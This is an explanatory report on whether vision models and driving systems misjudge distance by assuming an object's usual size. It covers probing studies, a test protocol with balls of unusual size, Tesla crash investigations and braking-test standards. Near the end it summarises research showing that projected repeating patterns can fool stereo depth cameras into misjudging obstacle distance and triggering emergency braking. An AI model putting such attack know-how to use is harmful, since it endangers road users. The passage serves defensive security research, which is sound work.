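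Calculating distance from familiar size requires representing an object's usual size separately from its distance. In *Human EEG and artificial neural networks reveal disentangled representations and processing timelines*, Lu and Golomb (2025) looked for this separation in human brain recordings and artificial networks using representational similarity analysis, which compares which pictures produce similar patterns of activity. They report that both represent real-world size and depth separately. But a model that measures distance correctly could also represent them separately, so this finding doesn't show which method a model uses.

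### Comparing "far" with "above"

Min and colleagues studied how a model's activations change with the relation it has to judge. They asked the model about the same picture twice, swapping the objects' names so that the correct answer reversed, as in "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?" They subtracted the activations for one question from those for the other to get the direction of the change, then averaged these directions over many pictures for each relation, including *far*, *close*, *above* and *below*.

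The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Min and colleagues combined four cosines into an entanglement index:

$$E=\tfrac14\left[\cos(\text{above},\text{far})+\cos(\text{below},\text{close})-\cos(\text{above},\text{close})-\cos(\text{below},\text{far})\right]$$

A positive value means that the model's direction for *far* resembles its direction for *above*. They also measured *distance coherence*, the average cosine between the distance directions from different pictures. They first reversed the directions for *close* so that all should point towards *far*. Coherence is high if the model represents distance in much the same way across pictures. The table compares both measures with accuracy on the photographs of EmbSpatial-Bench.

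| Model | Entanglement index | Distance coherence | Accuracy, farther object higher | Accuracy, farther object lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.279 | 0.075 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.457 | 0.043 | 54.7% | 32.6% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.539 | 0.052 | 49.0% | 27.1% |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, extra training on 2 million questions | 0.550 | 0.104 | 60.7% | 41.1% |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.362 | 0.182 | 87.0% | 59.7% |

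All five models have a positive index, but the index poorly predicts how much vertical position misleads them. Molmo-7B has the lowest index and the largest accuracy gap, at 28.6 points, while the further-trained NVILA-Lite-2B has the highest index and the smallest gap, at 19.6 points. But a version of that model with less extra training had both a higher index (0.606) and a much larger gap (42.2 points), so a higher index doesn't reliably mean a smaller gap.

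Distance coherence did better. Models with higher coherence on SpatialTunnel were generally more accurate on the misleading photographs in two other benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. But many of those models are versions of the same three, and these correlations don't show that coherence caused the accuracy.

The photographs could also produce some of the entanglement. In most of them, the farther object is also higher, so swapping the objects reverses both relations. A model that represented height and distance separately could therefore still have overlapping average directions. Repeating the analysis on pictures where height and distance are unrelated would help rule this out.

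The same method could compare the directions for *near* and *physically large*, but an overlap between them would not show that the model uses an object's usual size to work out its distance. Showing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Changing the activations

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues* includes an experiment of this kind for depth. The researchers used the probe's direction to read which object the model represented as nearer. They then pushed the two objects' activations apart along this direction, strengthening the order already represented. They did not use the correct answer to choose which way to push.

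| Model | Rendered scenes, misleading size | Rendered scenes, misleading position | Photographs, misleading size | Photographs, misleading position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.2% → 90.8% | 42.8% → 71.4% | 77.5% → 78.9% | 75.0% → 80.6% |
| InternVL3-38B | 39.0% → 44.8% | 24.2% → 32.2% | 70.8% → 70.8% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 43.2% → 51.8% | 34.0% → 37.6% | 60.3% → 52.6% | 39.6% → 38.2% |

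The direction can clearly influence Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on rendered scenes. The effect is much smaller on photographs, where Gemma-4-12B became less accurate. Even a large effect doesn't prove that the model normally relies on the direction, since changing the activations strongly enough may have effects that ordinary activations don't.

To test remembered size, the researcher would instead need a direction in the model's activations that separates kinds of object that are usually small from kinds that are usually large. If the model relies on remembered size, pushing a football's activations towards "small kind" without changing the picture should make the model place the ball nearer. None of these experiments did this.

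### A worked protocol

Changing the pictures is simpler and works for depth networks as well as VLMs. The protocol below uses a tennis ball, usually 6.7 cm across, and a football, usually 22 cm across. The tester renders each ball at both sizes, as Maltz and colleagues did with real dice and Rubik's cubes. Each ball lies on a visible floor 2 m from a camera that is 0.5 m above the floor. The camera, frame, lighting and background stay the same within each set of four pictures.

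| Ball in the picture | Familiar size | One default size for all balls (12.1 cm) | Correct measurement or ground contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball, 6.7 cm | 2 m | 3.6 m | 2 m |
| Tennis ball, 22 cm | 0.6 m | 1.1 m | 2 m |
| Football, 6.7 cm | 6.6 m | 3.6 m | 2 m |
| Football, 22 cm | 2 m | 1.1 m | 2 m |

The important comparison is between two balls of the same real size. They have the same apparent size and touch the floor at the same point, so only their markings and texture differ. A model that relies fully on familiar size will place the football 22/6.7, or 3.3, times as far away as the tennis ball. The other models in the table will place both at the same distance. The statistic to report is the logarithm of the model's ratio divided by the logarithm of the predicted one:

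$$R=\frac{\ln(\hat Z_{\text{football}}/\hat Z_{\text{tennis}})}{\ln(22/6.7)}$$

*R* is 1 when a model relies fully on familiar size and 0 when it does not rely on it at all. If a model places the football at 3.0 m and the tennis ball of the same size at 1.8 m, *R* is 0.43. For a VLM, the usual diameters it gives in answer to a text-only question should replace 22 and 6.7.

A second statistic compares one ball at its two sizes:

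$$A=\frac{\ln(\hat Z_{\text{small}}/\hat Z_{\text{large}})}{\ln(22/6.7)}$$

*A* measures the response to apparent size, whether or not the model recognises the ball. If a model relies fully on familiar size, *R* and *A* both equal 1. If it uses one default size for every ball, *A* is 1 but *R* is 0. If *R* is well above 0 and *A* is near 0, the model may only have learned that people photograph footballs from farther away than tennis balls.

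Several controls should accompany these pictures:

- Normal balls at 1, 2 and 4 m. If the model's estimates don't increase with the true distance, a value of *R* near 0 means nothing.
- A recognition check. A VLM should name each ball correctly, and a depth network should separate it from the floor. The tester should report how many pictures fail, because a football-sized tennis ball may not look like a tennis ball to the model.
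- The same balls against a plain background. If *R* is high there but low on the floor, the model has a size prior and uses it only when it lacks a better cue.
- Plain grey balls at both sizes, to show how the model responds to apparent size without a familiar object.
- Photographs of real balls made to the same sizes, in case the model treats rendered pictures differently.

The tester should use at least ten pairs of look-alikes, each against about 50 backgrounds. With only two kinds of ball, something other than usual size, such as colour or contrast, could affect the estimates. If *R* varies between backgrounds with a standard deviation of 0.25, then 50 backgrounds give the average for one pair to within about 0.07.

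The tester should report the average *R* for each pair and overall, with a 95 per cent interval. A *bootstrap* can supply the interval by recalculating the average on many random resamples of the data. Meivar and colleagues used 2,000 resamples for their comparisons. Here each resample should draw whole object pairs and then backgrounds within them, because pictures of the same pair are not independent. The average is safer than the median for VLMs, which may often repeat a round number such as "2 metres". The median could then be exactly 0 even when many answers changed.

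A value of *R* for balls on a floor may not apply to people on a road. If it did, a model with an *R* of 0.43 that treated the 1.2 m child as a 1.7 m adult would place the child at 23.2 m instead of 20 m. Checking this would require the same design with pedestrians, for example a short adult and a tall child, both 1.45 m tall and standing on the same spot.

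## Has this error caused crashes?

No published investigation has traced a crash to a wrong remembered size. The best-known claim concerns two motorcyclists who died in July 2022 when Teslas hit them at night. The presenter of a video channel suggested that the cars' software mistook a motorcycle's close-set tail-lights for those of a distant car. This is geometrically possible, but other cues in the image should have corrected the mistake, and the theory can't explain crashes in daylight. A failure to detect the motorcycle would explain more of the crashes. No public record shows what distance the software estimated in any of them.

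### Two deaths in July 2022

Autopilot is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. Insurance Journal describes both crashes. At 4:47 a.m. on 7 July, a Model Y collided with a Yamaha V-Star in the carpool lane of a freeway in Riverside, California. At 1:09 a.m. on 24 July, a Model 3 ran into the back of a Harley-Davidson in the carpool lane of Interstate 15 near Draper, Utah.

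The Utah driver told police that Autopilot was on, and the police said the driver had not seen the motorcycle. In California, the police were still investigating whether Autopilot was on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, suspected that Autopilot was in use in both crashes and sent teams to investigate.

The tail-light hypothesis comes from Ryan F9, who presents the motorcycling channel FortNine. RideApart's *Here's Why Tesla's Autopilot Might Have A Problem Seeing Motorcycles* summarises his argument. Both motorcycles were cruisers with tail-lights low and close together. At night a camera picks up a motorcycle's lights more easily than its outline, so the software may have mistaken them for those of a car much farther away. Tesla had been removing radar, which might have given the right distance. RideApart calls the reasoning sound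 but stresses that it is only a theory.

It is unclear whether the Utah car was using radar. According to RevZilla's *Federal officials investigating two recent crashes involving Teslas that killed motorcyclists* (2022), it was a 2020 Model 3, and Tesla didn't begin moving to cameras alone until mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla also switched off the radar in older cars through an update. The published accounts don't say whether this car had received the update. If its radar was still working, the hypothesis also has to explain why a direct measurement of distance didn't help.

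### How 30 m becomes 150 m

Nobody has published the spacing of the lights on the two motorcycles, so assume 0.3 m, and 1.5 m for a car. With a focal length of 1000 pixels, the motorcycle's lights at 30 m are 10 pixels apart in the image. The error law works for widths as well as heights:

$$\hat Z = Z\cdot\frac{\hat W}{W}=30\text{ m}\times\frac{1.5\text{ m}}{0.3\text{ m}}=150\text{ m}$$

Here *W* is the true spacing and *Ŵ* is the assumed spacing. The error is much larger than the factor of 1.42 for a child mistaken for an adult, because the software would also have put the object in the wrong category.

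The height of the lights in the image should be evidence that they don't belong to a distant car. The table assumes a camera 1.5 m above a flat road, with the motorcycle's lights at 0.6 m and a car's at 0.9 m. It compares how far below the horizon the motorcycle's lights appear with how far below it the distant car's lights would appear.

| True distance | Spacing in the image | Distance if taken for a car | Actual drop below the horizon | Drop expected for that car |
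|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 5 pixels | 300 m | 15 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 30 m | 10 pixels | 150 m | 30 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 12 m | 25 pixels | 60 m | 75 pixels | 10 pixels |

At 60 m the two drops differ by 13 pixels, little more than the ten pixels by which a car's pitching can shift the horizon. The difference grows to 26 pixels at 30 m and 65 at 12 m, so the mistake should become harder to sustain as the car gets closer. The low mounting assumed in the hypothesis further weakens it, since lower lights look nearer rather than farther away.

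The driving networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested on daytime images relied on vertical position and ignored size, the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. But at night the wheels and the shadow under a vehicle may be invisible, and a network might then rely more on the spacing of the lights.

### Would a wrong distance cause a collision?

A distance estimate that is five times too large explains tailgating more directly than it explains a car that never slows down, since the error doesn't by itself make the car drive into the motorcycle. Suppose the Tesla is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and its software keeps a gap of two seconds, or 60 m. If it multiplies every distance by five, it will settle dangerously close to the motorcycle, only 12 m behind. If the motorcycle then brakes at 5 m/s² and the Tesla holds its speed, they will collide after 2.2 seconds.

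The software could also estimate the time to collision correctly, because the size error cancels if both distance and closing speed are calculated from the spacing of the lights. The estimate could be wrong if the software got the closing speed another way, perhaps by assuming that a car in the fast lane travels at about the speed of the traffic. The software might also fail to measure the growth of the image, since the lights would move apart by only 0.4 pixels per second at a distance of 60 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s.

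Ryan F9 advises riders to move from side to side in the lane when headlights approach from behind at night. The geometry partly supports this, because a 1 m shift at 30 m looks like a 5 m shift at 150 m. That is wider than a lane, so it might reveal that something is wrong. However, the software could also interpret it as a distant car leaving the lane.

### What NHTSA found

NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since before the two crashes, initially because Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. It closed that investigation on 25 April 2024. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

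NHTSA attributed the pattern to a mismatch between what Autopilot let drivers do and its weak checks that they were paying attention. The agency called this a "critical safety gap" and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla had recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall worked.

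NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with suitable data. In 82 per cent of 135 incidents, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These figures are good evidence that drivers weren't watching, but they give little indication of why the cars didn't brake. NHTSA refers to circumstances beyond Autopilot's ability to detect and respond, which would cover both a motorcycle the software missed and one it placed too far away. The more detailed part of the analysis covers crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, a period that includes both motorcycle deaths, but neither document mentions motorcycles, tail-lights or misjudged distances.

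One of NHTSA's examples resembles the case of the child and the adult. In March 2023, a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit a minor getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concludes that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It gives neither the pedestrian's height nor the software's distance estimate, so we can't tell from this account whether the pedestrian's size contributed to the crash.

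### Later motorcycle deaths

Federal data released in October 2022 included four fatal motorcycle crashes from that spring and summer. CBS News' *11 more people killed in crashes involving automated-tech vehicles* lists two in Florida, one in California and one in Utah. The California and Utah crashes are presumably the two already described. Fortune (2022) cautioned that the data didn't show whether the technology or the driver was at fault.

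In April 2024, a Tesla hit and killed a motorcyclist near Seattle. Police found from the car's event data that it had been using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Fortune (2024) reported. FSD is Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a supervising driver. The event data are stronger evidence than a driver's statement that the system was on, but they don't show where the software estimated the motorcycle to be.

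The motoring site FuelArc then counted the deaths in NHTSA's data. Its article *Self-Driving Teslas Are Fatally Striking Motorcyclists More Than Any Other Brand* reports five fatal motorcycle crashes, all involving Teslas and most of them rear-end collisions. According to Futurism, the crashes happened in the three years from 2022.

Five deaths are too few to show that Tesla has a particular problem with motorcycles, even though all five involved Teslas. Teslas accounted for 273 of the nearly 400 crashes in NHTSA's first release of data, or about 68 per cent. If they had the same share of motorcycle deaths, there would be a one in seven chance that all five involved Teslas. NHTSA also warned against comparing companies, because Tesla collects crash data faster than others.

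The count could also be too low. NHTSA found that Tesla's remote data mostly cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and a collision with something as light as a motorcycle may not set them off.

The circumstances of the crashes matter more to the tail-light hypothesis than their total number. KayLeadfoot, who wrote FuelArc's analysis, rejects the hypothesis in *TL;DR*, an online discussion of that analysis, because many of the crashes happened in broad daylight with no lights on. KayLeadfoot had identified three of the motorcycles: a Kawasaki Vulcan, a Yamaha V-Star and a Yamaha YZF-R6. The first two are fairly low, but the R6 is a racing-style motorcycle with lights mounted high.

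This is a forum comment that gives no crash times. If the five deaths include those in Riverside and Draper, at most three happened in daylight. Even so, one confirmed daylight crash would show that Teslas can hit motorcycles for some other reason, though it wouldn't prove that the night crashes had the same cause.

### Other explanations

Several things may have gone wrong in the same crash, and the explanations fit different parts of the evidence.

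| Explanation | Crashes it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The software took the lights for those of a distant car | Night crashes with two close-set lights | Daylight crashes, and why other cues did not correct the mistake |
| The software missed the motorcycle or lost track of it | Day or night, any motorcycle | Why it missed this one and not others |
| The driver was not watching | Any crash with the system on | Why the car did not brake |
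| The car was closing too fast | A very slow or suddenly braking motorcycle | Whether this happened, since the accounts give no speeds |

Fortune (2017) mentions an earlier crash, in Norway in 2016, in which, according to the authorities, a Tesla did not properly recognise a motorcycle and injured its rider. A Stanford researcher quoted in the same article estimated that Autopilot classified about 30 per cent of other cars and 1 per cent of cyclists. This is one person's estimate for an old system, but if the software often failed to classify small road users, it could go wrong before size became relevant.

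High closing speed would be dangerous even with a perfect distance estimate. A car closing on a motorcycle at 20 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs 28.6 m to match the motorcycle's speed, so it would barely avoid a collision if it first reacted at 30 m.

The driver's failure to see the motorcycle also fits every other explanation in the table. People misjudge motorcycles too, partly because small images look distant, so a driver who looked might still have reacted late.

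### Trailers, fire trucks and the moon

An object's size or shape may have mattered in other crashes, but they don't fit the familiar-size error well. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer crossing a highway, killing the driver. Tesla said Autopilot didn't detect the trailer because of its "high ride height" and its position across the road (Fortune, 2016).

Tesla's account describes a failure to detect the trailer. If the software did misjudge the distance, the ground-contact cue is a more likely cause than remembered size. Suppose the trailer's lower edge was 1.1 m above the road and the camera was 1.5 m above it. A system that mistook this edge for the point where the trailer met the road would estimate 3.75 times the true distance, placing a trailer 40 m away at 150 m. Nobody has shown that Autopilot made this error.

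Crashes into fire trucks are even harder to explain by this error, because a system that mistook a fire truck for a car would judge it to be closer than it was and brake early. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated a crash in Culver City, California, in which a Tesla was following another vehicle in a carpool lane. When that vehicle moved over to avoid a parked fire truck, the Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at about 31 mph (50 km/h).

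A system that mistook the full moon for a yellow traffic light would be a closer match to the tail-light hypothesis. At a focal length of 1000 pixels, the moon is about 9 pixels wide, the same as a 30 cm lamp 33 m away, so the system would place the moon at about 33 m instead of 384,000 km. Here too, the remembered size causes a distance error only because the system has already misidentified the object. Braking for the moon could cause a rear-end collision, but no crash appears to have been blamed on it.

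### Camera-only driving

The most important recent official findings are in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

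In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related. Tesla said a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

This makes non-detection a more credible explanation for the motorcycle crashes, since it shows that the problem occurs in Tesla's camera-only system. But the conditions differ. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear ordinary darkness, so the investigation might not cover a crash on a clear night.

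The letter also shows how little outsiders know about the system. NHTSA asks for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", and for the distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. For each crash, it asks for video and a recreation of what the car's screen would have displayed, including other road users. This recreation might show whether the software had placed a vehicle too far away or failed to detect it.

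The public may never see the answers. Nearly all 55 documents on the investigation's web page are fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Hill and Parkinson (2026) had the same problem with federal crash records that November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

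Driver inattention also remains a possible explanation. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this.

These crashes have intensified an older dispute about whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines cameras with radar and lidar. In August 2026 its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that cameras alone could roughly match a human driver, but that with "weak sensing" safety stops improving too early. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026) reports one of his examples, in which lidar identified a pedestrian in a dust storm when the cameras picked up almost nothing.

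Dolgov did not name Tesla, and Tesla doesn't seem to have answered him directly. When Tesla dropped radar, its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued that vision had become so good that radar only added noise. He also argued that because people drive with eyes and a brain, cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to drive too. In November 2026 he said the computer in current cars was enough for "superhuman driving", according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026).

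Waymo has the better argument about the familiar-size error. Radar and lidar measure distance from a returning signal, so a motorcycle 30 m away reads as 30 m away however far apart its lights are. The software still has to detect the motorcycle in the signal and decide what to do when the camera gives a different distance, so Musk's complaint about noise has some merit. Radar also didn't prevent the 2016 crashes, which happened about five years before Tesla began to abandon it.

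The published crash figures don't show whether distance errors have caused crashes, because none of them separates those crashes from the rest. Waymo has driven 220 million miles with only passengers aboard, compared with 380,000 driverless miles for Tesla. Tesla reports one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver and one per 2.0 million for Teslas driven manually with their safety features on. Nobody has independently audited those numbers, and they describe FSD together with a supervising driver. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* cites a calculation by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed three times as often as human drivers, even with a monitor at the wheel.

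## Is it a distinct failure that safety evaluation should test for?

Reliance on remembered size is probably one case of a broader problem, in which a model gives the usual answer to an unusual input. It still deserves its own test, because its errors follow a known law and tests of other shortcuts would miss them. The main US and European tests of automatic braking vary speed and other conditions but use targets of fixed size. A second sensor helps a good deal, although stereo cameras make their own distance errors on repeating patterns.

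### What would make it distinct

This would reasonably count as a separate kind of failure if it had its own cause, produced errors of predictable direction and size, needed its own remedy and did not show up in average scores.

Remembered size is certain to be the cause of distance errors only where engineers wrote a typical size into the system, as in programs that assume everyone has an adult body. The evidence is weaker for models that learn from examples. The early driving networks did not use object size, and the errors of newer depth networks have other possible explanations. VLMs seem to answer questions about size largely from memory, but nobody has shown that this distorts their estimates of distance in metres.

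The case that the error is predictable is stronger, because the error law gives the error's direction and size when a system relies fully on an object's typical size. The error also affects particular objects, which helps distinguish it from other errors of scale.

| Source of the error | What comes out at the wrong distance | Direction | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered size | Single objects of unusual size | Small ones too far, large ones too near | The object's real size, or a cue that doesn't use size |
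| Wrong focal length | Everything in the picture, by one factor | Too far if the focal length is too high | The true focal length |
| Wrong horizon | Everything standing on the road, more so at long range | Too far if the horizon is too low | Tracking the camera's tilt |

Remedies aimed at size have worked. When Wang and colleagues resized the cars in their training scenes, a detector trained in Germany recovered 56 per cent of the accuracy it had lost on American roads. But radar, or a clear view of where the child's feet touch the road, would also locate the child correctly, and would correct many errors unrelated to size.

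Average scores hide the error only when unusual sizes are rare. One child among a hundred pedestrians barely changes the average, but the larger cars in the American datasets caused an obvious drop in accuracy. The fact that averages can hide the error is a reason to test for it separately, but it doesn't show that the error is a distinct kind of failure, because averages hide every kind of rare failure.

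### One shortcut among many

A *shortcut* is a rule that works on usual data because of a correlation and fails when that correlation no longer holds. The assumption that an object has a typical height is a shortcut by this definition. So are MonoDepth's dependence on the dark shadow under a car and the tendency of VLMs to treat whatever is higher in the picture as farther away.

If remembered size is just another shortcut, it needs no category of its own. Developers should vary their training data and test what happens when each correlation is broken, with object size as one item on a long list. It might not be near the top, because the driving networks depended on image position rather than remembered size, and the official findings on Tesla crashes point to inattentive drivers and undetected objects. Testing unusual sizes would take time away from testing for failures that investigators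 have documented.

That is a serious objection, and the evidence doesn't fully resolve it. But it concerns priorities, and a size test would take fairly little effort.

### A rabbit with four ears

The error may also be one result of a general tendency to rely on learned knowledge over what an image shows. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested for this tendency by asking VLMs to count the parts of familiar things in 554 pairs of AI-generated pictures. One picture in each pair shows something ordinary, such as a rabbit, and the other is the same except for the number of ears, legs, wheels or other parts.

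The average accuracy of 16 VLMs fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary pictures to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent, although each human answer was the majority choice of 25 people, which removes individual slips. In 77 per cent of the models' errors on altered pictures, they gave the usual number. Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9 per cent, but scored 47.5 per cent on altered ones.

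The wording of the questions doesn't explain this. When the researchers wrote "animal" instead of "parrot", the results hardly changed, so recognising the parrot in the picture was enough to bring up the usual number. They then tried several ways of weakening the effect:

| Change | Gain in accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to be counted | 4.3 points |
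| Warning the model that some pictures had unrealistic counts | 4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason first (four models) | 3.8 points |
| Increasing attention to the parts to be counted (14 models) | 3.3 points |

The last result suggests that the models had some evidence they weren't using. But the gain is small, and it is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result because Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

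The models also gave the usual number far more often when a part was missing (64 to 67 per cent) than when there was an extra one (22 to 36 per cent). A test of remembered size should include objects both smaller and larger than usual, because a model's error rate might differ between the two.

The rabbit case is similar to that of the child and the adult, because in both, recognising the thing brings up a stored number that replaces the real one. But a model can count all four of the rabbit's ears in the picture without knowing anything about rabbits, whereas it can't get the child's height in metres from the picture. Against a blank background, it therefore can't distinguish the child from a more distant adult, however carefully it examines the picture.

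Using a typical height is then reasonable, provided the system also reports how uncertain the answer is. It becomes the same mistake as in CounterCount only when the model underweights better evidence in the picture, such as feet on a visible road. Making a model attend more closely to the image may therefore be enough for counting ears, but estimating distance also requires a source of scale.

Both broader explanations could be right about how the error arises, at least in VLMs, but neither provides its size. A braking engineer would find it much more useful to know that a model will place a 1.2 m child up to 42 per cent too far away than to know that it will probably do worse on unusual pedestrians. A model could also count rabbits' ears perfectly and still misjudge the child's distance.

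### Stripes and stereo cameras

Distance estimates can go badly wrong without any remembered size. A stereo camera calculates distance from the disparity, or sideways shift, between its two images. If its lenses are a distance *B* apart, the disparity in pixels is

$$d=\frac{fB}{Z}$$

The calculation works only if the system finds the same point in both images. On a fence with evenly spaced bars, it may match one bar with its neighbour. If the fence faces the camera and its bars are *P* metres apart, each bar of error changes the disparity by *fP*/*Z* pixels, and the estimate becomes

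$$\frac{\hat Z}{Z}=\frac{B}{B+kP}$$

Here *k* is the number of bars by which the match is off, positive when the disparity is too large. With lenses 12 cm apart and bars 4 cm apart, a mismatch of one bar places a fence 20 m away at 15 m or 30 m.

The error from stripes, like the error from remembered size, is a fixed ratio that doesn't depend on the range or the focal length, so a simple formula isn't enough to make remembered size a special case. But the direction of the error is harder to predict for stripes, because the match can shift either way.

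*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026), a University of Florida study of this weakness, showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to control the distance that a stereo system estimates. The researchers trace the vulnerability to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, and report finer control than the whole-bar jumps in the formula above.

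The researchers tested two standard matching algorithms, three learned models, a model that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In a driving test, half a second of the pattern triggered emergency braking.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the error doesn't require an attacker, because repeating patterns also occur naturally. According to rusdtp.ru, a Russian site that relays one of the October reports, a system can still assign high confidence to the wrong distance. This is plausible because the neighbouring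 bar looks as good a match as the right one.

The team's remedy supports classifying distance errors by cause. For the traditional algorithms, the researchers wrote software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents a wrong match, and they modified the learned models to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi contrasts this with simply adding more training data. Neither change would help a system judge the distance to a child of unusual height, just as better knowledge of children's heights would not help it with a fence's repeated pattern.

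### What a second sensor changes

At short range, a second camera removes most of the size problem. With a focal length of 1000 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, the child at 20 m has a disparity of 6 pixels, and an adult at 28.3 m would have one of 4.2. A system that measures disparity to within half a pixel can easily tell these apart. In the same comparison with the child at 60 m, the disparities are 2 and 1.4 pixels, and an error of half a pixel covers most of the difference.

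Adding the second camera introduces a new kind of error, but it is still worthwhile because few objects cause both kinds. Relying on remembered size leads to errors with unusually small or large things, while stereo matching has trouble with repeating patterns. A child behind railings is an exception, since both errors can occur. The system can also treat a disagreement between the two estimates as a warning.

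It can lose that advantage if it merges the estimates carelessly. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) reports that disturbing one view of a commercial stereo camera corrupted the combined depth estimate even though the other view was clean.

Yao and colleagues found that their illusions misled both single-camera and stereo methods, and proposed using a VLM's common sense to choose between the two estimates. That may work well for a flat painting that looks three-dimensional. For the child, it could reintroduce the remembered-size error, because a VLM that mistook the child for an adult would judge 28.3 m plausible, and their illusions don't test for this.

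Radar and lidar, which measure distance directly, avoid the problem more completely. But the University of Florida reports the same basic weakness across the systems its team tested, including one that combined stereo with lidar. A direct measurement protects the child only if the system gives it enough weight when it conflicts with the camera estimates.

### Dummies of fixed size

ISO 21448 is the international standard for vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken. It calls a circumstance that sets off such a hazard a *triggering condition*. Low sun that blinds a camera is a typical example, and an unusually short pedestrian could be another. The standard describes a process for finding and testing these conditions but doesn't prescribe a set of test targets. Each manufacturer's analysis therefore determines whether its tests vary object size, and outsiders rarely see that analysis.

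The US rule on automatic emergency braking, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, is more specific. It requires a car to warn its driver and then brake without touching a target vehicle or a pedestrian dummy. In the vehicle tests, the car's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's braking can vary, but the target sizes are fixed. The targets are one vehicle, which simulates a passenger car, one adult dummy and one child dummy, so no test uses a motorcycle.

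According to the accompanying regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, precise specifications for the targets allow testers to get repeatable results. That is a good reason not to use random sizes, but testers could add a third dummy with an equally precise specification and still get repeatable results.

Testing with a child dummy already gives some protection against this failure. Suppose a car travelling at 40 km/h brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs 8.8 m to stop, and it starts braking when it estimates that a pedestrian is 12 m away. If the estimate is based on a height of 1.7 m, the car stops in time for an adult of that height. With a child dummy 1.2 m tall, it starts braking when the dummy is actually 8.5 m away, hits it at about 8 km/h and fails the test.

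A system that had learned one height for adults and another for children would pass. If it then assumed that a toddler 0.85 m tall was the height of a 1.2 m child, it would place the toddler at 1.41 times its true distance, which is almost the same error again. The test track may also be easier than a street, because it has to be even, with a slope of no more than 1 per cent, and the ground-contact cue works best on that kind of surface.

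The rule isn't yet in force. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029, and that a carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces only a proposal, dated 24 November 2026, to move the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment.

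NHTSA's reason is that the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement doesn't mention object size, but in it the agency requests data on false braking, which is relevant because a car that treated every pedestrian as small would brake falsely more often. Some truck drivers already complain of false alarms, including braking for the shadow of an overpass, according to Land Line.

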